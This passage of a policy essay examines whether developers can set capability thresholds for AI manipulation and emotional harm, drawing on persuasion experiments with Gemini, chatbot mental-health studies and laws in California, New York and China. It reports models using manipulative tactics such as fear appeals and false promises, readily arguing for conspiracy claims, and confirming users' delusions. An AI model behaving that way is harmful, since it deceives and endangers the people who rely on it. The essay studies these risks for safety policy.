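The finding is useful, but it depends partly on the flip cards. On their own, the cards strengthened 58 percent of beliefs in health, where they were reviews by other users, but only 17 percent in finance, where they gave analysts' views. The model told to manipulate people strengthened a larger share of beliefs in health than in finance, even though its odds ratio was far lower in health. The researchers also suggest that safety training may have made the model less engaging on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful.

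They also tested only one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Its effects differed by subject, but the results don't show whether a model that is more persuasive in finance would also be more persuasive in health. To find out, researchers would have to compare several models on the same subjects. If models that are more persuasive in one subject turn out to be more persuasive in the others, a developer might need to test only one subject to learn whether its next model is more dangerous.

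Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more likely to act on their opinions about policy and health, even though the conversations and cards strengthened fewer of their beliefs. Thresholds based on belief and on behavior could therefore rank the countries in opposite ways.

### Persuading without manipulative tactics

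Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or guilt, making false promises and turning people against an outside group. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the model changed people's minds about policy almost equally often in both cases. The instructions made a clear difference only to beliefs about health and to the strengthening of beliefs about finance.

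Some tactics may backfire. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those in which the model blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to change more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. Another AI model counted the tactics, and it agreed with human reviewers on only 57 percent of a set of difficult cases.

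The small effect of manipulative tactics makes safeguards harder to design. A developer can train a model not to use threats or false promises, and that would be worth doing because such tactics are wrong even when they fail. But if the model persuades people about as well without them, the training will do little to limit its influence. The model can still explain and argue, and those abilities also make it useful as a teacher or adviser.

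Large experiments on political persuasion support this interpretation. In the largest, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions changed persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models packed their answers with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 40 percent of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

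In a study published in *Nature* the same year, Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 people took part in the American study, in which a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Here too, the models persuaded voters mainly by presenting facts and evidence, as Akbulut and colleagues note in their review of this research.

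The result about training poses a problem for capability thresholds. If special training increases persuasive power more than using a larger model does, testing the ordinary version of a model may badly underestimate what someone could do with its weights. A developer would have to train a persuasive version of each model and test that too. Developers already do something similar for weapons risks when they test versions of models that lack the usual refusals.

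A model's willingness to persuade is separate from its ability to do so. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus agreed to argue for controversial and conspiratorial claims almost every time, but less often for clearly harmful ones, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the safety research group FAR.AI. The follow-up found that newer versions of GPT and Claude had improved, while Gemini had become worse. Google, which has a manipulation threshold, therefore fell behind a company that had dropped its own on this measure. Google's threshold concerns what a model can do to people's beliefs, so a model can stay below it while becoming more willing to argue for anything.

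### How Gemini scored against the threshold

Google uses a smaller version of the same experiment to check its models. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people in the UK either talked to a model instructed to persuade them or read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wasn't significantly better at changing beliefs or behavior. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold.

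A study of this size can miss a moderate improvement. If two models each talk to 200 people and about half of them change their minds, a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the models could easily be chance. A developer that compares each new model only with the previous model could therefore find "no significant difference" several times in a row while its models slowly became much more persuasive. Comparing every model with the same flashcards, as Google also does, helps guard against this.

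Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the new model's highest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and that it stayed below the alert threshold. The card doesn't give the odds ratio that would have reached the threshold. The nine studies had found a ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance, so the highest figure evidently depends on which experiments the company counts.

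Without a published number, outsiders can't tell whether 3.6 is just below the alert threshold or far from it. Shanghai AI Laboratory had already found that most of the models it tested crossed its own early-warning line. The two organizations tested different models in different ways, but the contrast suggests that the result depends heavily on where a developer sets the line.

### What the European Code requires

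European rules leave developers less freedom over whether to assess manipulation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four specified systemic risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

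For each systemic risk, a company has to decide in advance what it will accept, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. It may replace the tiers with other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four that the Code specifies.

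OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet this Code. On a plain reading, the Code requires OpenAI to define tiers for manipulation even if monitoring would handle the risk better, as OpenAI argues, because the exception doesn't cover manipulation. OpenAI could reply that it has created a tier for the risk and will define it as the research matures, and regulators would have to decide whether that is enough. Google's single exploratory level is closer to what the Code describes, though a level with no published figure is only loosely measurable.

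The AI Act itself regulates manipulation by its outcome. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. The Code instead calls on developers to prepare for manipulation on the basis of capability. European regulators evidently considered the two methods compatible, since they applied both to the same risk.

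### From a changed opinion to severe harm

None of these experiments shows that a model can cause harm on a severe scale. Showing that would have been unethical, because researchers would have had to talk people into ruining their health or finances. King cautions that behavior in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world. The participants in the nine studies also knew they were in a study, had little to lose and talked to the model only once.

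A hypothetical election shows how much else has to happen for a persuasive chatbot to change the result. Suppose 30 million people vote and one candidate leads by 300,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. The other side persuades 3 million voters to talk to its chatbot, and 5 percent of them, or 150,000 people, switch to its candidate. Each switch narrows the lead by two votes, so the race is tied. But if only 40 percent of the effect lasts until election day, 60,000 people switch and the leader still wins by 180,000. If the leading candidate has a similar chatbot, the two effects may largely cancel out.

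Even reversing an election result would not by itself meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though many people would call it a catastrophe for the country. The obstacle to a threshold here is OpenAI's decision to define severity in terms of lives and money, not the speed of the harm or the difficulty of measuring it.

Akbulut and colleagues make a case for acting on weaker evidence. They suggest that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society, so they designed their experiments to detect small harms. This is the usual argument about diffuse harm, applied to something that Google treats as a possible catastrophe. But small effects add up only if they push in the same direction. A thousand companies that each nudge customers toward their own product distort a society less than one government that nudges everyone toward the same belief.

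Manipulation can also cause harm suddenly. A model might convince one laboratory worker to hand over a dangerous sample, or one official to approve an attack. That risk looks much more like the ones that already have capability thresholds, because a single success could cause harm that nobody could undo. The experiments so far provide little evidence about it, since persuading a trained person to break an important rule is very different from changing a volunteer's preference between two supplements. A developer that wanted a firmer threshold could start with this narrower danger, for instance by testing in a realistic exercise whether a model can persuade security staff not to follow a procedure.

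The disagreement between OpenAI and Google is good evidence that developers choose which risks get thresholds. OpenAI used a persuasion scale and then decided that the category didn't belong, while Google studied much the same risk and decided that it did. The nature of persuasion still limits what either choice can achieve. Google's threshold remains exploratory after two versions of its framework because nobody knows how large a change in opinion would lead to severe harm. The threshold did give Google a reason to run experiments on more than 10,000 people, while OpenAI's empty tier has produced less so far.

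## Emotional dependence and mental-health harm

OpenAI left its manipulation tier empty, but it has measured emotional harm in some detail. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance, along with emergencies such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests for new models. California, New York and China have written rules that apply when a user shows signs of trouble, regardless of the model's general capabilities. Emotional harm is therefore a good test of the counterclaim that developers could set thresholds for diffuse harms if they chose to.

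### The abilities behind three kinds of harm

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when their need for it damages the rest of their life. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the warning sign as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. A capability threshold for dependence would have to be based on skill at warm, attentive conversation, which every leading chatbot already has and which users want. The same replies that comfort a widower might, over time, make it easier for him to avoid his friends.

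A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it confirms a false belief that a user holds because of illness, such as a belief that the government is following them. This uses the model's ability to accept a premise and elaborate on it, which a novelist might rely on every day. The danger comes from the model's propensity to do this when the user is sincere and unwell.

The third harm is failing to respond properly to a suicidal user, either by missing the signs or by noticing them and answering badly. A more capable model would usually do better, since indirect hints are hard to recognize. A capability threshold for this harm would therefore have to be a minimum, the reverse of Karnofsky's tripwire, and might keep a model off the market until it was good enough at recognizing suicidal users.

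### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are the best-known figures. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around then, so the first two groups each included roughly 1.2 million people and the third roughly 560,000. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

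These figures show how many people a safeguard might need to reach, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and some who use ChatGPT will mention them to it. Others may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis, and be helped by it. To separate these cases, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot differently.

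### A four-week trial

In a four-week experiment by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot (Fang 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes how the trial measured the effects. The researchers registered their questions in advance and used published questionnaires, which scored loneliness from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. They also measured how much participants socialized with other people. Unlike most safety tests of chatbots, the trial measured what happened to users as well as what the model wrote.

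Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. Two developers might therefore reach opposite decisions about the same feature if one set a limit on loneliness and the other set a limit on dependence. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce both problems compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice.

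People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this finding is weaker evidence of harm. The researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so heavy use might cause loneliness, or lonely people might talk to chatbots more. Fang reports the finding as a correlation. The trial also compared only different ways of using a chatbot, so it can't show how any of them compares with not using one. A follow-up could randomly give half the participants a daily time limit and see whether they became less lonely.

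### Patterns in real conversations

A much larger Anthropic study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the company's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

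To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of several scales. On the attachment scale, a moderate case is a user who tells the chatbot that it understands them better than anyone, and a severe case is one who no longer knows who they are without it. On the separate dependence scale, a case is severe when a user says they can't get through the day without the chatbot. It makes sense to separate the two, because someone can be very fond of a chatbot and still manage well when it is offline.

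About 0.076 percent of conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This category includes inventing information as well as confirming delusions, so it isn't a count of delusional users. In some of the worst conversations, Claude answered elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" while the user's suspicions grew over dozens of exchanges. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis.

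Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018 percent, users had taken actions they seemed to regret, such as sending a message Claude had written for them. The researchers consider these figures a probable lower bound, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

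The transcripts are closer to evidence of cause than OpenAI's weekly counts, because they show what the model said before the user acted. They still don't show what the user would have done otherwise. Someone who already believed in a conspiracy might have acted on it after reading a website. The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out that month, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them, because the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed too.

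A change in what people use a chatbot for can affect the overall rate as much as a change in the model. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent in software development. Suppose that relationships make up 10 percent of a chatbot's conversations and that the rate in all the others is 0.5 percent. The overall rate is then 1.25 percent. If the share of relationship conversations doubles, the overall rate rises to 2 percent, although the model behaves as before. A limit on the overall rate could penalize a company for attracting people who want to talk about their lives, so a sensible limit would apply to each kind of conversation separately.

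Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations overall. This matters for developers that train models on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before the sycophantic update of April 2025. It also means a company can't rely on complaints or falling satisfaction to reveal the problem.

Tests with invented users avoid some of these difficulties because every model faces the same conversations. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and ran them on six major models, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models generally did well when the user spoke openly about suicide but worse in ambiguous cases. A second test used signs of eating disorders that users might present as dieting, discipline or fitness. Role plays can show that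 one model recognizes hints better than another, but not how many lives the difference would save, because they involve no real patients.

### Scores without a published pass mark

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card that describes the model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, one from August 15 and an updated one from October 3. Each version's score is the share of difficult conversations in which it produced nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid.

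| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm: user shows intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models had been handling badly, so a score of 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed most unwell users in August. But OpenAI created the reliance and delusion tests and ran them on the August version only after it had launched, so no score on them could have stopped the launch.

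OpenAI later added both tests to its pre-deployment safety review, according to its system card for GPT-5.1. OpenAI had promised after the sycophancy episode that behavioral problems could block a launch, so a bad score could in principle hold back a model, but the October addendum gives no score at which this would happen. OpenAI wrote the policies, chose the conversations and had AI models do the grading, and it would also set any pass mark used internally.

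If OpenAI had published a pass mark of 0.95 for all four tests, the October version would have passed on emotional reliance and failed the other three. Blocking it would have kept the August version in service, which scored worse on all four. Weapons thresholds don't have this problem, because the older model is usually less dangerous. A pass mark for emotional harm would need to account for the model people would use in the meantime, for example by requiring each new version to beat the old one and by setting a deadline for reaching the full standard.

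The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it. On the automated test of emotional reliance, the share of bad answers fell from 49.3 to 2.4 percent, a cut of about 95 percent. OpenAI estimated a cut of about 80 percent in real use. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These figures come from different conversations and baselines, so they don't contradict one another. But OpenAI uses the same written guides to train its models and to track their performance, so a near-perfect automated score is less impressive than it looks.

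Outsiders have applied a stricter standard. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* rated the risk of using chatbots for teenagers' mental-health support "unacceptable". The organization, which reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It acknowledged that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but found them unsafe across the wider range of conditions that affect young people. It had no power to keep any of the four off the market.

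### Laws with a trigger in the conversation

Legislators have mostly put the trigger in what a user says or does. The main rules work as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | Required response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Signed October 2025; annual reports start in July 2027 |
| | A known minor keeps chatting for three hours | Remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | |
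| New York's companion law | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| | A session starts, or lasts three hours | Tell the user that they aren't talking to a human | |
| China's interim measures | A user shows signs of overdependence | Display a prominent warning | In force since July 15, 2026 |
| | A user continues for two hours | Display a reminder | |
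| | A user shows suicidal intent | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | |
| California SB 1119 | A chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor | Alert the parents | Signed September 10, 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also contains a rule that looks more like Karnofsky's. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The act defines a companion chatbot partly by its abilities, as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. Read literally, this is an if-then rule with a capability condition, because a chatbot with these abilities must have a safeguard in place before anyone uses it.

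That condition does little to separate safe models from dangerous ones, since a general-purpose chatbot can easily have the abilities it describes. The act exempts systems based on their use, including bots that only do customer service and video-game characters that can't discuss mental health. The required safeguard is also fairly weak. The operator must maintain a protocol and publish its details, but the act doesn't set the share of suicidal users the protocol must identify. It requires "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts but, as the legal news service Mondaq points out, doesn't specify any.

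An earlier version of the bill would have produced better evidence. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, operators would have had to submit to regular outside audits and report how often suicidal thoughts came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised them. The final act drops the audits and requires only the number of crisis referrals and a description of the protocols. Referrals are a poor measure of safety. If two companies each have 1,000 suicidal users, and one detects 900 of them while the other detects 200, the company with worse detection will report fewer referrals and may appear to have fewer users in danger.

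People injured by an operator's violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the central section of that state's law, similarly bans AI companions that have no protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. It requires "reasonable efforts", so it too doesn't specify how often the protocol must work.

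Neither the California act of 2025 nor the New York law sets a trigger for emotional dependence itself. An adult could spend every evening for a year with a companion chatbot and lose touch with other people, yet never say anything for which the laws would require the operator to do more than give a routine reminder.

### China's wider rules

China's measures cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They forbid companies to cater to users excessively in ways that induce dependence or damage real relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a company must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities before launching such a service, and again after significant technical changes or once the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000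 monthly users. If the company discovers a major safety risk, it must take steps such as restricting functions or suspending the service.

This combines a trigger in the user with checks on the whole service, and the user numbers work like those in the European rule for very large platforms. But the assessment has an important gap, because it doesn't score emotional dependence as a separate category (Just Security, *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, 2026). It does cover related matters, such as how long people use the service. Companies also have to decide for themselves what counts as continuing emotional interaction.

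The largest companies responded by removing features. Doubao and Qwen, China's two biggest AI apps, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. In early July, both gave users about ten days' notice that they would shut down user-created personas, some modeled on dead relatives or partners. Some parents were relieved, while other people grieved or were angry at losing a companion they had talked to for years. Smaller apps kept running, and Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed Doubao users to another of its apps, built around chatting with personas.

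The shutdowns show that withdrawing a companion as a safeguard may hurt the people who depend on it most, whereas holding back a model because it might help build a weapon denies customers a useful tool. An if-then rule for emotional harm would probably need a gentler response, such as closing the feature to new users while existing users gradually move away from it.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which is probably too small to have driven the shutdowns. The authorities can also suspend a service, and app stores can refuse to list one that has skipped its assessment. Both are much more serious threats to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

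### Demands for tests before release

In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about harmful chatbot conversations. *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the group as bipartisan, although Gizmodo noted that the attorneys general of California and Texas had not signed.

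The letter asked for more than the companion laws do. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, it demanded safety tests before release to ensure that models don't produce harmful "sycophantic and delusional outputs". It also asked companies to let independent auditors examine their models, notify users exposed to such outputs, and recall a product "if you cannot stem" the dangerous ones. The recall demand is close to an if-then commitment because it ties a costly response to the model's behavior. But it doesn't specify how many dangerous replies are too many. A model that talks to hundreds of millions of people will produce some, and a company could argue that it had stemmed them once the rate fell.

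The letter isn't a law, but the attorneys general have some leverage because they can enforce existing laws. According to Inside Investigator, they reminded the companies that in many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a criminal act or to coerce a person into suicide.

California's SB 1119 goes part of the way toward these demands. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family says ChatGPT played a role. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans and exposes companies to liability if they fail to act. OpenAI supported it. A June 2026 draft in the bill tracker of CalMatters, a California news organization, required companies to assess risks to children before releasing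 a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a summary written after the signing, describes an annual assessment and an independent audit whose reports stay confidential. Problems can spread much faster than an annual check would catch them, as when OpenAI's sycophantic update reached all its users in two days.

### Objections to acting on these measurements

Severe cases are so rare that even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms, as with filters for dangerous biology questions. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent. A detector that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 1,350 people who are at risk and nearly 10,000 who aren't. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more real cases.

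The harm from false alarms depends on the response. Showing a hotline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but telephoning 10,000 families could do a great deal, particularly if a teenager has confided something that isn't safe to discuss at home. A rule should therefore require stronger evidence for a more intrusive response, perhaps by having a trained person review the conversation before anyone contacts a parent.

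Rarity also makes changes harder to detect. A company would need about 78,000 users in each group to detect a fall from 0.15 to 0.10 percent, by the same formula that gave 435 people per group for a laboratory trial. ChatGPT has far more users than that, but a small companion app may not have enough, even if its users are lonelier and at greater risk.

Ranking companies by their users' rates of dependence can mislead, because users choose their chatbots and a high rate may only mean that an app attracts lonely people. A company can avoid this problem by randomly giving some of its users a new version and others the old one, so that the two groups are about equally lonely at the start. If dependence then rises faster with the new version, the version is the likely cause. Companies can already release updates to a fraction of their users, so the main extra step is to measure how those users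 are doing.

Privacy is a harder problem. Emotional dependence develops over months, but privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to judging one conversation at a time. A company would have to link a year of someone's most intimate conversations to see them gradually give up their friends. It could instead give volunteers questionnaires every few months, much as the OpenAI and MIT trial did over four weeks. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the company could study them without secretly monitoring everyone else. Triggers tied to a user's age raise a related problem, because a company can't apply them without knowing who the user is. Even in China, which has a national identity system, children can register with an adult's details.

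Clinicians disagree about what a good answer looks like. When OpenAI asked experts whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people who each called half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so on that assumption the experts were about halfway between chance and full agreement. AI ratings are also imprecise. In Anthropic's study, more than 95 percent of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human ones, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe, and a threshold might lie between those two.

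A limit doesn't have to cover the disputed cases. Clinicians may disagree about how firmly a chatbot should question an odd belief, but hardly any would want it to tell a frightened person that secret agents are following them. A developer could have three clinicians judge each reply and count only those all three reject. This rate would understate the harm, but it would be hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion.

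The last objection is that strict limits will make chatbots useless to people who need them. A model that answers every mention of sadness with a hotline number will score well on safety but drive away people who have nobody else to talk to. Just Security cites a medical study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental-health advice, and 91.7 percent of those users found it helpful. That figure may overstate the benefit, since Anthropic's study found that users also tend to approve of conversations that may distort their judgment. Still, some of the benefit is probably real, and a developer can count both missed cries for help and needless referrals. It might set a limit on each, so that it couldn't meet the first limit simply by referring everyone.

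### Are these if-then commitments?

All these rules have conditions and responses, but each lacks something that Karnofsky's version requires. A crisis referral, like a filter that blocks a question about nerve agents, limits the harm from one conversation but never requires the company to hold back a model. The bans on operating without a protocol do require that, but they apply to nearly every companion chatbot from its first day, whatever its test results, so they are general safety requirements more than tripwires.

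OpenAI's tests have the opposite gap. They measure the model before release, and the company says bad behavior can stop a launch, but it hasn't published the score that would stop one. The attorneys general ask for both a test and a recall, but they set no numerical threshold and their request isn't binding. Only China requires a company to submit an assessment before launching a service, but the assessment doesn't separately score the dependence that the rules are meant to prevent.

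A developer could set a threshold for emotional dependence using existing methods. It might give a new version of its chatbot to 50,000 volunteers and the old one to 50,000 others, and ask both groups to complete the dependence questionnaire at the start and after eight weeks. It could promise in advance not to release the new version if its users' average score rose by 0.1 points more than the other group's. The choice of 0.1 would be somewhat arbitrary, and eight weeks might be too short to catch the slowest cases. But the developer would be committing to delay a release if a measured condition was met, and this would require no agreement about how warm a chatbot should be. This would be an outcome threshold, and none of the evidence on emotional harm points to a level of general ability that could serve as the trigger instead.
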